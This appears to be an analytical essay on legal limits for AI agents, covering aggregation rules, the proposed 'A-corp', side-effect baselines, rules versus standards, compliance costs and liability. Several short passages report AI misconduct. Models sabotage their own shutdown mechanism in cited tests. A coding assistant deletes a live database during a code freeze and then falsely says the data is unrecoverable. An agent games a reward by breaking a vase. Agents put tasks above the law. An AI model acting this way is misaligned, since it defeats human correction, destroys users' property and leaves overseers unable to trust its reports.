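The US rules on commodity derivatives give more detailed instructions for adding up accounts. These derivatives include futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something such as wheat at a set price in a later month. A position limit caps how many contracts a speculator may hold. The rules set these limits, exempt genuine hedges and determine which accounts to add together, according to the *Aggregation of Positions Proposal*, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published in 2013. The hedging exemption protects, for instance, a miller who buys wheat futures to fix the cost of wheat the mill will need.

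Unless an exemption applies, a trader must add up:

- all positions whose trading the trader controls
- all positions in which the trader has an ownership interest of 10% or more
- the positions of anyone with whom the trader is acting under an express or implied agreement.

Suppose the limit is 1,000 contracts. A trader holds 400, directs the trading of 350 in a friend's account and owns 15% of a company that holds 300. The trader's total is 1,050, which is over the limit, because the company's contracts count in full.

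The difficult cases involve companies that share an owner but trade independently. Under the 2013 proposal, an owner with a stake between 10% and 50% could file a notice to keep the company's positions separate from its own, while an owner with more than 50% would have to apply case by case. The CFTC adopted final rules in 2016, but its staff have issued letters relaxing enforcement ever since the rules took effect, and firms have not been filing some of the reports. Adding up accounts is evidently burdensome even in a market where contracts are standardised and brokers know who holds each account.

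The control test would suit agents well. A deployer that can instruct and stop ten agents controls all ten, whatever names their accounts are in. The agreement test would be harder to apply. If two companies use agents built on the same model, both may respond to a price drop with the same large order, without communication between them. It would be hard to call that an implied agreement, but the combined effect on the market could be the same as if they had agreed. Agents also hold many different kinds of things, from unpaid orders to passwords, and nobody keeps a central record of them as brokers do for futures.

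### Giving agents a company of their own

Arbel and colleagues propose to create such a record by making agents act through a new kind of legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. AI systems would run it, but people would own it and would have to disclose their identities. Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and an act would legally be the A-corp's if, and only if, it carried that certificate. The owner would give the certificate to a managing AI, which could pass on limited permissions to other agents.

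Arbel and colleagues designed the A-corp to make liability work, but it would also make a cap easier to apply. Copies of an agent acting under one certificate would share one balance sheet, so a regulator could check what the A-corp owns and owes without counting the agents inside it.

Arbel and colleagues argue that the law should not only link agents to people but also give agents themselves a reason to behave, because owners cannot foresee or watch every decision. This requires knowing which agents share the same goals. They use the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna for what Betty does will not deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as either gets what she wants, punishing one still fails, because she can hand her assets to her sister first. The law would have to treat twins who share goals in this way as one person.

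It is unclear which kind copies of a model resemble. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which some models sabotaged their shutdown mechanism, and did so more often when their instructions also said that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues suggest that at least some models extend self-interest to their copies. But the models were told both things at once, so the prospect of never running again could explain the result without any concern for copies.

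The A-corp is supposed to make this question unnecessary. An agent would hold the resources it needs through an A-corp. A managing AI that gave broad permissions to an agent with different goals could lose those resources, so it would have reason to choose agents carefully. A-corps with careless managers would run out of money and computing power. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to act like single agents with stable goals and obey the law to protect their assets.

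This is a prediction about a market that does not exist yet. A badly managed A-corp could do a lot of harm before it failed, and might then be unable to pay for the damage. One person could also own twenty A-corps, each below the cap, so the regulator would still need rules like the CFTC's for counting them together. The cap would also not cover anything that agents acquired outside an A-corp. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption will not be enough, and suggest enforcing the requirement at points such as access to computing power and US markets.

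The certificate also works better for capping commitments than for capping changes such as deletions. A supplier can refuse an order that lacks a certificate, but the lack of one does not prevent an agent from deleting a database, even if the law does not regard the deletion as the A-corp's act.

Lynn LoPucki, whom Arbel and colleagues cite, argued instead for a ban on businesses run by algorithms, on the grounds that such businesses would be useful mainly for crime. Jack Balkin holds that the law only has to allocate rights and duties among human beings. His approach is enough for a cap on a deployer's total, which depends on whom an agent works for and not on its goals. A legislature could therefore adopt the certificates and the public record of owners without accepting the theory about agents' goals.

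### Changed compared with what?

A cap on changes needs a baseline, a state of the world to compare with the actual one. AI safety researchers studied this problem from about 2016 to 2020, mostly with simulated agents in small grid-like worlds. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others, gave the example of a robot that is told only to move a box and knocks over a vase on the way. Researchers wanted to penalise such side effects without listing every object the robot should leave alone.

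Suppose an agent maintains a database of suppliers and may change at most 500 records a day. One day the agent changes 200 records and the staff change 400 others. If the baseline is that morning's database, 600 records are different and the agent appears to have broken the cap. The agent could even reduce the total by reversing the staff's work.

One remedy is to compare the database with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing all day. Courts ask a similar question when they decide whether a defendant caused a loss. On this baseline the agent has changed only 200 records, but any harm it prevents also counts as a change. If the agent blocks a faulty file that was about to overwrite 1,000 records, those records differ from what they would have been without it, and it exceeds the cap. It could get back under the cap by letting the file in later. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues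 at DeepMind described the same problem in 2018, using the example of an agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts it back on the belt to break because that is what would have happened without the agent.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the agent has blocked the file, doing nothing leaves the records intact, so the agent gains nothing by letting the file in. This baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent writes a script on Monday that alters 1,000 records on Wednesday, the only difference on Monday between writing it and doing nothing is a new file. On Wednesday, the script runs whether the agent acts or not. To catch the change, the measure has to include the script's predicted effects on Monday.

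Since 2025, agents have also caused damage of this kind in working systems. Arbel and colleagues cite a case from July 2025 in which an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database, with records on more than 1,200 executives, during a code freeze. The assistant then falsely claimed that the data was unrecoverable, which is a reason not to rely on an agent's own report of what it has changed. The baseline was easy to choose in this case because a code freeze is in effect a cap of zero on changes, measured from the moment the freeze begins. A copy of the database from that moment would show what was missing.

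Many databases can log which account made each change, so a regulator can count an agent's direct changes without guessing what would have happened otherwise. But if the agent doubles a price in an online catalogue and 40 customers cancel their orders, the log contains only the price change. To work out how many cancellations it caused, someone has to estimate how many of those customers would have cancelled anyway. A cap that a regulator can check reliably will therefore probably have to cover only direct changes, and leave indirect losses to claims for damages.

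## Rules, standards and the cost of complying with them

A legislature that wants to limit how many database records an agent changes could set a rule, such as a maximum of 500 a day, or a standard, such as no more changes than the task reasonably requires. Rules and standards impose costs on different people at different times, and economists use those costs to explain when each is preferable.

### Three stages of cost

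The best-known analysis is by Louis Kaplow, a law professor at Harvard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared costs at three stages:

1. Lawmakers write the law. A rule usually costs more at this stage, because they have to work out in advance what it should require.
2. People decide how to act. Under a rule they can look up the answer, while under a standard they have to predict what a court or regulator will decide.
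3. An adjudicator, such as a judge or regulator, applies the law to what somebody did. Under a rule, the adjudicator only has to establish the facts. Under a standard, the adjudicator must also decide what the law required in those circumstances.

How often a law applies matters most, because lawmakers bear the main cost of a rule once, while the main cost of a standard recurs with each new case.

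Kaplow adds that people are more likely to do what the law intends if they can easily find out what it requires. Korobkin's *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (2000) gives the example of a law against driving faster than is reasonable. Some drivers will go too fast without knowing it, and others will drive much more slowly than they need to for safety. A limit of 65 miles per hour avoids both mistakes, though it may be too fast on a foggy night.

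### A break-even example

Suppose a rule on agents' spending costs $1,000,000 to write and $50 each time somebody applies it. A standard costs only $100,000 to write but $5,000 each time, because a lawyer or judge has to study the circumstances. After *n* applications, the total costs are:

- rule: $1,000,000 + $50*n*
- standard: $100,000 + $5,000*n*

The two totals are equal when 4,950*n* = 900,000, or *n* ≈ 181.8. The rule is therefore cheaper from the 182nd application.

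| Applications | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1,000,500 | $150,000 |
| 181 | $1,009,050 | $1,005,000 |
| 182 | $1,009,100 | $1,010,000 |
| 10,000 | $1,500,000 | $50,100,000 |

These figures are invented and based on the assumption that the rule and the standard lead to equally good behaviour. If the rule also blocked useful work worth an average of $4,950 or more per application, it would never become cheaper than the standard.

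### Rules that cover too much or too little

Lawyers call a rule overinclusive if it forbids harmless conduct and underinclusive if it permits harmful conduct. In Korobkin's example, a law forbids noise above 100 decibels after 10 p.m. The law is underinclusive because it lets a man play his stereo at 99 decibels beside an open window, a few inches from a sleeping neighbour. An overinclusive rule might require every manufacturer to fit a safety device, even on products whose design makes it useless.

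A cap of $100,000 on open commitments could be both too strict and too lenient. It would stop the purchasing agent from ordering $110,000 of steel that the company could cancel free of charge, but allow a non-refundable $90,000 order from a supplier that is about to go bankrupt.

Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, argues that people often confuse when a law's content is settled with how detailed it is, and so conclude from such cases that standards are more precise. A law is a rule if lawmakers settle its content before people act, however simple or complicated that content is. The $100,000 cap would still be a rule if it excluded orders that the company can cancel for free and counted twice any non-refundable orders from shaky suppliers.

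A standard can be crude in practice. It allows a court to consider everything relevant, but nobody pays for a series of expert studies in an ordinary negligence case with modest stakes. Kaplow points out that tax codes and many safety regulations distinguish more situations than a jury would if asked what tax or precaution was appropriate. If a rule seems too crude, that may therefore be a reason to add detail to it rather than replace it with a standard.

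Detailed rules take more work to write and to learn, but people can ignore details that do not concern them. Kaplow imagines complicated rules on the routes that lorries carrying hazardous goods may take. Most drivers never carry such goods and need not read the rules, while firms that carry them every day will study the rules closely. High total spending on compliance may therefore mean that the details matter to many firms, rather than that the law is too complicated.

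This defence of rules has a limit. Korobkin notes that even a complicated rule will miss facts that nobody foresaw. This is a serious problem with agents, which can fail in ways that few legislators would think to write an exception for, such as ordering live fish for an office shop.

### Why the choice is separate from inputs and outcomes

Either kind of limit can be a rule or a standard.

| | Rule | Standard |
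|---|---|---|
| **Input limit** | "$40,000 of orders a day" | "a reasonable budget for the task" |
| **Outcome cap** | "$100,000 of open commitments" | "no more open commitments than the company can safely carry" |

Kaplow's argument helps to choose between the columns but not between the rows. If a company and a regulator cannot agree on "a reasonable budget", they will probably also disagree about what the company "can safely carry". A figure would settle either dispute. But if the daily ceiling of $40,000 fails because the company is slow to pay, changing it to "a reasonable daily amount" will not help, because the ceiling still does not count unpaid orders from earlier days.

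The term "ex ante" can be confusing because Kaplow uses it for content that lawmakers settle before people act, whereas an ex ante limit on an agent is one that somebody applies before the agent's action takes effect. The $100,000 cap is a rule even if a regulator first checks compliance a month after the agent acts. A law requiring an official to approve any "reasonable" long-term contract would apply a standard before the contract takes effect.

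A law that contains a figure is not always a pure rule. The five-year supply agreement discussed earlier is worth $180,000 at face value, but the company could leave it for $9,000. Until lawmakers say which figure counts, a company has to predict the answer, just as it would under a standard. Korobkin places laws on a spectrum from rules to standards. A speed limit gradually becomes a standard if judges keep excusing drivers who exceed it. A standard that requires flats to be "habitable" becomes partly a rule if courts keep following an earlier decision that a flat without heating is not.

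### What agents change

Agents act often, which seems to favour rules. If the purchasing agent places 20 orders a day, each for $2,000, it reaches the 182nd order on its tenth working day.

But no company would pay a lawyer $5,000 to assess a $2,000 order. It would more likely take advice once, on the agent's general instructions, and use it for every order. The cost of legal advice therefore depends on how many times somebody has to work out what the law requires, which can be far fewer than the number of actions. The rule would still be cheaper if 200 companies each needed one opinion, or if as few as 19 companies each used agents for ten kinds of task and needed separate advice on each.

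AI agents do many kinds of work, which favours standards over rules. Korobkin argues that standards suit disputes in which many different facts matter, because one standard can replace a long list of rules. A budget that is generous for booking a flight may be far too small for a month of market research, so lawmakers writing rules would need to set a separate figure for each task.

Standards also need less updating when circumstances change. Korobkin gives the example of a safety device that is too expensive to be worth installing one year and cheap enough the next. A standard requiring worthwhile precautions works in both years, but lawmakers would have to amend a rule about the device. If they had to rewrite the $1,000,000 rule every year while the standard lasted five years, the rule would become cheaper than the standard only from the 990th application in those five years.

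A rule on computing time, unlike a rule on dollars, would need frequent rewriting because AI models are quickly becoming able to do more with the same amount. A numerical limit is therefore most promising for money spent in common, repetitive work such as buying parts, while a standard suits computing budgets or tasks that agents have just begun to do better.

### When only the company knows its costs

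Kaplow's 1992 analysis assumes that anyone can find out how much compliance costs if they pay for the research. In practice, often only the company knows its costs. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, show that a standard can help a regulator learn these costs by watching what companies do.

One numerical example from their model can be converted into dollars and applied to AI agents. Suppose a safeguard on purchasing agents benefits the public by $50,000 per deployer. It costs some deployers $10,000 and others $100,000, and the regulator must set the same requirement for all of them. The regulator expects about half to have low costs but is very unsure of the true share.

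If the regulator requires the safeguard in advance, the average cost is $55,000 and the average benefit is $50,000. The best advance rule therefore does not require the safeguard, and the public gains nothing.

Under a standard, the regulator announces that deployers must take due care and that it will judge them later. Each deployer must guess what the regulator will require. A deployer with low costs infers that others probably have low costs too, so it expects a strict requirement and installs the safeguard. A deployer with high costs reasons the opposite way and waits. The regulator can now see how many deployers have low costs, and if more than 55% do, it requires the safeguard from everyone. Deployers that guessed wrong pay $5,000 to change their systems.

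The regulator gains more from waiting when it knows less at the start. The average gain is about $7,600 per deployer if every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely at the start, and about $4,600 if shares near the middle are more likely.

Waiting can also be a mistake in this model. If changing systems later is expensive, a single large company can skip the safeguard on purpose, knowing that the regulator will not think the change worthwhile. Kotowski and colleagues find that a rule is better in that case, provided the company probably has low costs. A regulator that deals with a handful of very large deployers should therefore be more willing to set a figure in advance than one that deals with thousands of small ones.

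Two of the model's assumptions are hard to meet with agents. The model assumes that the regulator knows how much the safeguard benefits the public, but nobody has a reliable figure. It also leaves out any damage that agents do while the regulator is learning.

### How people misjudge standards

Both Kaplow's analysis and the model assume that people respond rationally to uncertainty about the law. Korobkin drops this assumption. In one set of experiments, people who read the same description of a lawsuit thought the facts favoured whichever side they were playing. A deployer will probably interpret "a reasonable budget" in the same self-serving way and set its agent's budget too high. More disputes will also reach court, because each side expects to win.

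Judges are prone to hindsight bias. People who know that something happened tend to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand, and Korobkin reports that even trained and experienced decision-makers find this hard to avoid. Suppose a company gives an agent a $50,000 budget that any expert would have approved, and the agent spends it all on defective parts. A judge who knows the outcome may decide the budget was unreasonable. If a rule capped spending at $50,000, the judge would only have to check whether the agent had spent more. Hindsight bias could be especially strong with agents, because their mistakes often look absurd afterwards.

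Korobkin suggests two remedies. Courts could judge companies by what others in the industry do, which is harder to reinterpret in hindsight than "reasonableness". But many uses of agents are too new to have an established practice. Courts could also keep the result from whoever assesses the decision. If a company saved the instructions and data that its agent had at the time, an expert could assess the budget from those records alone.

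Rules can also weaken the restraint people already show. Some people keep their music down out of consideration for their neighbours, but once the law permits anything up to 100 decibels, they may start to think of 99 as considerate. Similarly, a company that would have kept its agent to $30,000 of open commitments might come to see a legal cap of $100,000 as the normal amount.

Korobkin concludes that neither economics nor psychology shows that either rules or standards are better in general. The better choice depends on which costs are largest in the case at hand.

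### Using AI to apply standards in advance

Language models could weaken the case for rules by making standards cheaper to apply. Before each large order, a company could ask a model whether a court would consider the order reasonable. If this reduced the cost of applying the standard in the break-even example from $5,000 to $500, the rule would be cheaper only from the 2,001st application. If it reduced the cost to $50, the rule would never become cheaper.

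The model's answer is only a prediction, however, and a court may disagree. The company can rely on it only if courts or regulators commit to following the model. In that case, people can find out what the law requires before they act, which makes the law a rule in Kaplow's sense. Kaplow makes the same point about a ban on releasing "hazardous" substances. If everyone knows that courts will rely on a particular government study of which substances are dangerous, the ban works almost like a list of banned substances.

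An agent is also a poor choice to judge its own actions. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) introduces a test of whether agents comply with US copyright law and finds that they tend to put the task above legal constraints. A separate model might do better, but somebody would have to check it. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026) describes a system that assesses texts for compliance in a Canadian and Quebec context, and compares the system's assessments with manual ones. This comparison shows whether the model agrees with the human assessors, but not whether a court would agree with either.

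AI should make rules cheaper to write and comply with as well, since models can help lawmakers draft detailed exceptions and help companies find the ones that apply. It is unclear whether the savings would be greater for rules or for standards.

### What deployers pay under each kind of limit

The choice between inputs and outcomes affects a deployer's costs in other ways.

| Cost | Input limit | Outcome cap |
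|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Often low, because many tools for building agents already include timeouts. A budget in money may need new software | The company needs one record of what all its agents hold, and a method for valuing it |
| Metering | Software can count tokens, time and spending as the agent uses them | The company has to combine orders, payments and cancellations, often from several systems |
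| Audit | An auditor compares the logs with the limit | An auditor also checks the valuations and looks for holdings that are missing from the record |
| Human approvals | Staff approve each use of a restricted tool or extra money | Staff approve only actions that would take the total too high |
| Useful work refused | The agent cannot do harmless work that needs more than its allowance | The agent cannot do harmless work once the total is at the cap |

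An input limit is usually cheaper to set up and measure, while an outcome cap tends to reduce spending on approvals. Suppose 30% of the purchasing agent's 20 daily orders need a restricted tool, and an employee spends ten minutes approving each one. The approvals take an hour a day, which at $60 an hour costs $15,000 over a year of 250 working days. Under a cap, the company could avoid most of that cost as long as it kept its open commitments low.

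Either kind of limit can block useful work. If a machine breaks and the factory needs $60,000 of parts at once, the daily ceiling of $40,000 delays a third of the order until the next day. That delay costs $30,000 if the factory loses that much each day the machine is out of use. The cap would have allowed the whole order if the company had no other unpaid orders. But if the company already has $95,000 of open commitments, the cap blocks even a routine order for $6,000, while the daily ceiling allows it. The amount of work refused also depends on how many agents share the cap and how the company checks it.

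*Performance, Process, and Design Standards in Environmental Regulation* (Hueth and Melkonyan, 2003) uses a mathematical model to find the best way to regulate a polluting firm. The regulator can require a particular technology, monitor how the firm operates it, or measure the pollution and penalise the firm if there is too much. The firm knows more about the technologies than the regulator does, and may prefer one for its own reasons.

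Measuring the pollution works best if measurement is cheap and the necessary penalty would not bankrupt the firm. Requiring a technology is better if measurement is expensive and the regulator knows nearly as much as the firm about the options. Monitoring the firm's operations is worthwhile if it costs little. The best policy can also combine these approaches, as in food safety, where regulators require certain equipment, inspect the work and test the product.

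For agents, these results favour capping outcomes that companies already record, such as unpaid orders, and limiting inputs where outcomes are expensive to measure. For example, it is expensive to count the customers an agent misleads, so a regulator might do better to restrict which customers the agent can contact.

### Companies that comply in different ways

An outcome cap can also be cheaper because companies differ. Suppose two manufacturers are both slow to pay, like the one in the earlier example, and each has $800,000 of open commitments. The legal goal is to keep each company's commitments below $100,000.

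A daily ceiling strict enough to achieve this would leave both companies without seven-eighths of their parts. Under a cap, the first company could keep ordering as before and pay its suppliers sooner. It would need to borrow about $700,000 more, which at 6% interest would cost $42,000 a year. The second company might have to pay 12%, or $84,000. It would instead order parts only when it needs them and pay on delivery if it could arrange this for $50,000 a year. The regulator would not need to know either company's interest rate.

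Allowing companies to trade parts of their caps could reduce costs further. Suppose reducing commitments by $10,000 costs one company $200 a year and another $900. If the first company cuts an extra $10,000 and sells the unused room to the second, their combined commitments stay the same and together they save $700 a year.

Trading caps makes sense only if the harm depends on the companies' combined total. If the cap is meant to keep each company able to pay its debts, a company that buys a larger cap becomes more dangerous, whatever the other company does.

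### Evidence from pollution control

Most of the evidence on these savings comes from environmental regulation. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment run with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. The study covered 318 coal-burning plants in and around the city of Surat, all of which had to install devices that continuously measured their soot and dust emissions.

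The regulator left 156 plants under the existing rules, which required pollution-control equipment and set the same maximum concentration of particles for every plant. The other 162 plants joined a market for emissions permits. The regulator capped their combined emissions, gave away 80% of the permits, auctioned the rest and let plants trade them all. After each period of four to six weeks, it fined plants in proportion to any emissions above what their permits allowed.

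Plants in the market held enough permits 99% of the time, whereas only 66% of plants had met the concentration limits before the experiment. Plants in the market also emitted 20–30% less than the other plants. From 8,433 bids to buy and sell permits, Greenstone and colleagues estimated what it cost each plant to reduce its emissions. They found that the market lowered these costs by 11% for the same amount of pollution.

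The 11% does not isolate the difference between limiting inputs and capping outcomes. The existing rules already combined the two by requiring equipment and limiting the concentration of particles. The market added trading and a different system of fines. The fall in emissions also had several causes, including a cap that proved stricter than the existing rules and that the regulator later tightened.

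*The impact of trading on the costs and benefits of the Acid Rain Program* (Chan, Chupp and colleagues, 2018) covers 761 US coal-fired generating units that could trade permits to emit sulphur dioxide. Compliance in 2002 cost $200 million less, in 1995 dollars, than it would have under a uniform performance standard with the same total emissions. An official forecast had put the saving at more than $3 billion a year. Both policies limit outcomes, so the $200 million saving came from letting companies share out the reductions differently.

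A market in Chile comes closer to isolating the cost of limiting an input. Regulators there could not measure particle emissions well enough, so they limited the capacity of plants' boilers. According to Greenstone and colleagues, the cheapest ways to reduce particles were to clean the exhaust gases or change fuel, but plants got no credit for either. The market closed after natural gas became cheaper and many plants switched to it, which made boiler capacity an even worse guide to pollution. A limit on agents' tokens would have the same weakness, because a company that made its agent safer, for instance by letting it place only orders that the company can cancel, would get no extra tokens.

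However, accurate measurement took years to arrange in Gujarat. Greenstone and colleagues proposed emissions markets to Indian regulators in 2010, when the country had no technical standards for continuous monitors. A panel drafted them in 2013, and the market opened in 2019. Unpaid orders are easier to count than soot, but a legislature that wanted to cap passwords or altered records would need to develop similar measurement standards first.

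### Compliance costs in 2025 and 2026

The available estimates for AI cover companies that make high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, not companies that deploy agents. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, a Parliament Magazine article critical of the Act, puts the cost for a 50-worker firm that makes a high-risk AI tool at €320,000–600,000 initially and up to €150,000 a year afterwards. *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters* (2026), by ACT | The App Association, reports that European Commission assessments put the cost for one high-risk product in the hundreds of thousands of euros. The association, which represents technology companies, notes that postponing the duties does not make them cheaper.

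The German AI Association's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites a Commission projection that simplifying the rules will save up to €5 billion by 2029. The changes to the AI Act are part of a broader package that also amends data protection and cybersecurity law, according to a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026). The AI changes may therefore account for only part of the savings. All three organisations that published these cost figures wanted lighter regulation. Kaplow's argument about hazardous goods is also a reason not to treat high compliance costs as proof that a law is badly designed.

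Fixed costs weigh more on small firms because they are spread over fewer workers. An initial cost of €320,000–600,000 is €6,400–12,000 per worker in a firm of 50. It would be €64–120 per worker in a firm of 5,000 that paid the same amount for one product.

A numerical limit on a purchasing agent should cost much less, because it would not require the same documentation and testing. But the cost would still be largely fixed. A company whose accounting system already lists unpaid orders could check a $100,000 cap with little extra work. A small firm that keeps its orders in emails and spreadsheets would first have to build that record. A prepaid account holding $40,000 may be a cheaper way for such a firm to comply, even if it sometimes delays a useful order.

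## Penalties after a breach and when they deter

A firm that finds a cap too expensive to follow can also ignore it and risk the penalty. A cap that a regulator checks only afterwards works if the penalty makes that choice unattractive. In *Prior Regulation versus Post Liability* (1977), the economist Donald Wittman analysed this kind of problem as a choice between monitoring inputs and monitoring outputs. For example, the police can check how fast people drive, or courts can make drivers pay for the accidents they cause. Wittman paired inputs with regulation in advance and outputs with liability afterwards, and most later economic work on penalties compares the same two combinations.

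### Four factors that favour liability or regulation

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine whether liability after harm or regulation in advance works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm can pay for it, whether anyone will sue, and what each system costs to run.

Liability leaves decisions to the party that creates the risk, so it works best when that party understands the risk better than a regulator does. The manufacturer with the purchasing agent knows which parts it needs and which orders it can cancel, but it probably knows much less about how the underlying model behaves. Logue's *In Praise of (Some) Ex Post Regulation* describes a couple who run a small roadside hotel well but do not realise how much harm the lack of modern sprinklers could cause. A small firm that buys a ready-made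 agent is in a similar position, and a regulator that collects incident reports from thousands of firms may know more about the risk than any one of them.

Deployers vary widely in their ability to pay. A large manufacturer can pay a $1 million fine, but a two-person company may not be able to, even if its agent can place as many orders as the manufacturer's. Economists call a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full penalty or damages for a harm.

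Victims are less likely to sue when they cannot trace a harm to its source or when many people each lose a little. Agents make tracing harder, and Arbel and colleagues point out that everyone who builds or uses an agent has a reason to want harms to be hard to trace. Breaching a cap may also leave no victim. A supplier that is paid on time has no reason to complain that the buyer's open commitments exceeded a $100,000 cap, so only a regulator would act.

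Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, is more optimistic about lawsuits. He argues that agents require targeted changes to tort law, the law on compensation for harm, rather than a new system. Courts already deal with uncertain causation in medical malpractice cases, where it may be unclear whether better treatment would have helped the patient. This experience could help a victim prove a case against a known deployer, but it would not help the victim identify an unknown one.

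Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) argue in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* that the threat of a lawsuit is a cheaper way than a permit system to make people careful when they cut down a tree in a garden. For air pollution, they find regulation cheaper than having every victim sue. An actual lawsuit is expensive, though. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, cites a survey of the US tort system in which victims received only 42% of what defendants paid. A fine for exceeding a cap should cost less to impose than damages, because the regulator has to establish the total but not who lost what.

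### When a penalty deters

Suppose a deployer would gain *G* by exceeding a cap and faces a probability *q* of a penalty *F*. If its assets are *A*, it can lose no more than *A*, however large the penalty. A deployer that cares only about its average profit will comply if

*q* × min(*F*, *A*) ≥ *G*,

where min(*F*, *A*) is the smaller of the two amounts. The left-hand side has the same form as the expected payment in Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, where a party that causes harm pays the smaller of the harm and its assets, and only if someone sues.

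In a hypothetical case, a company can make $50,000 by letting its agent exceed the cap to stock up before a price rise. The company has assets of $100,000 and a one-in-five chance of being penalized. Its expected penalty is at most 0.2 × $100,000 = $20,000, which is less than the $50,000 gain, so it expects to profit from the breach. Raising the fine from $100,000 to $10 million makes no difference, because the company cannot pay the extra amount.

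If the regulator can also seize the $50,000 gain, the expected penalty rises to 0.2 × $150,000 = $30,000, which is still less than the gain. The regulator would have to raise the chance of a penalty to one in three. If it cannot recover the gain, for instance because the company has already spent it, the chance would have to be one in two.

The formula leaves out some of what influences companies. An owner who fears bankruptcy may comply even when a breach is profitable on average, and so may a company that expects to lose customers over a breach. But penalties may deter a company less if it is already close to bankruptcy, because it has little left to lose.

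*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that people who can't fully cover a liability act as if it were only as large as their assets. Someone with $30,000, for example, treats a $100,000 liability as a $30,000 one, so they may take up an activity that causes more harm than it is worth and take too little care while doing it. A deployer with too few assets to cover the harm its agents cause could similarly run too many agents and supervise each one too little.

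Deterrence also depends on the conditions for liability. Suppose a deployer has $150,000 and victims always sue. Spending $10,000 on checks would reduce the chance of a $1 million harm from 10% to 5%. The checks are worthwhile because they prevent an average of $50,000 in harm.

- Under strict liability, the deployer pays for any harm its agent causes. The checks save it 5% × $150,000 = $7,500, so it does not buy them.
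- Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If the checks count as reasonable care, they remove its whole expected liability of 10% × $150,000 = $15,000, so it buys them.

A fine for every breach of a cap resembles strict liability. A legislature could give poorer companies a stronger reason to take precautions by waiving the fine for those that had specified checks in place. But companies with those checks would no longer pay for the harm that remains despite them, so they might still run too many agents.

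### Who should bear the penalty

An agent may exist for only a few minutes, and it owns nothing, so the deployer would have to pay any fine. If a court ordered the agent deleted, the deployer could start another copy. A penalty on the deployer can deter breaches because the deployer can change the agent's instructions, choose a different product or stop using agents.

Arbel and colleagues agree that deployers should be liable but argue that this is not enough. They give the example of a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. The law punishes the employee too, because Walmart often could not have foreseen the rampage, whereas the employee could have chosen not to do it. They would penalize agents for the same reason. An agent already changes its plans when a tool is slow or expensive, and Arbel and colleagues expect it to respond to legal penalties in the same way. It would not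 have to be conscious or afraid for this to work, but it would have to need the money and computing power that a court could take from its A-corp, the type of company they propose for agents.

A penalty can deter an AI agent only if the agent knows about it while choosing what to do and expects to be pursuing the same goal when the penalty arrives. A fine next spring is unlikely to deter a purchasing agent that shuts down every evening. Withholding the agent's money in advance works regardless of what the agent expects, but that is an input limit rather than deterrence.

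The A-corp could also make it harder to collect penalties from people. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so an owner would normally lose only what they had invested. If an owner put $10,000 into an A-corp, a one-in-five chance of a penalty would cost them at most $2,000 on average, however large the penalty. Courts can already hold owners personally liable if they put too little money into a company or use it to hide fraud. Arbel and colleagues want courts to apply these rules strictly to A-corps, and would consider unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it.

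Penalties on a firm may not affect the people who run it. The law professor Brian Galle argued in *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation* (2015) that managers may ignore a penalty if they expect to leave before it is imposed. Logue accepts in a reply that this is a serious weakness of acting afterwards. Criminal penalties are one answer, because the threat of prison can deter people who have little money to lose, but Shavell notes that they are expensive for society to impose.

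### Using regulation and liability together

Many industries face both kinds of control. In the United States, drug companies must test a medicine before selling it and can still be liable if it harms someone. Economists have given two explanations of why using both controls can be better than using either alone.

In Shavell's 1983 model, firms differ in how much harm they could cause, and the regulator cannot tell them apart, so it must require the same level of care from all of them. That level is too strict for the safest firms and too lenient for the most dangerous. If firms are also liable for harm, the more dangerous ones take more care than the regulator requires, so the regulator can lower the requirement and spare the safer firms some unnecessary expense. If firms are very poor or victims rarely sue, liability adds nothing and the requirement should stay the same. Liability works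 best alone when firms can always pay and victims always sue.

Kolstad and colleagues assume that firms can always pay and victims always sue, and find a different reason to use both. In their model, a firm is liable only if it took less care than the court requires, but it has to choose its level of care before it knows what that is. If care *x* costs *C*(*x*), the expected harm is *A*(*x*) and the chance that the court will find the care inadequate is *R*(*x*), the firm minimises

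*C*(*x*) + *A*(*x*)*R*(*x*),

while society wants to minimise *C*(*x*) + *A*(*x*).

Extra care reduces both the harm and the chance of liability. If a firm is only slightly unsure of the court's standard, a little more care almost eliminates its risk of liability, so it takes more care than society needs. If it is very unsure, more care barely reduces that risk, so it takes too little.

A legal minimum can help by changing what a deployer expects a court to require. Suppose a deployer thinks there is an 80% chance that a court would require no checks on its agent and a 20% chance that it would require $100,000 worth. If the law requires at least $10,000 of checks, and the deployer concludes that no court will accept less, it rules out the possibility of no checks and expects the court to require $100,000.

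| Spending on checks | Expected harm | Cost to society | Deployer's expected cost without a minimum | Deployer's expected cost with a $10,000 minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $90,000 | $90,000 | $18,000 | Not allowed |
| $10,000 | $75,000 | $85,000 | $25,000 | $85,000 |
| $20,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 | $32,000 | $80,000 |
| $40,000 | $45,000 | $85,000 | $49,000 | $85,000 |

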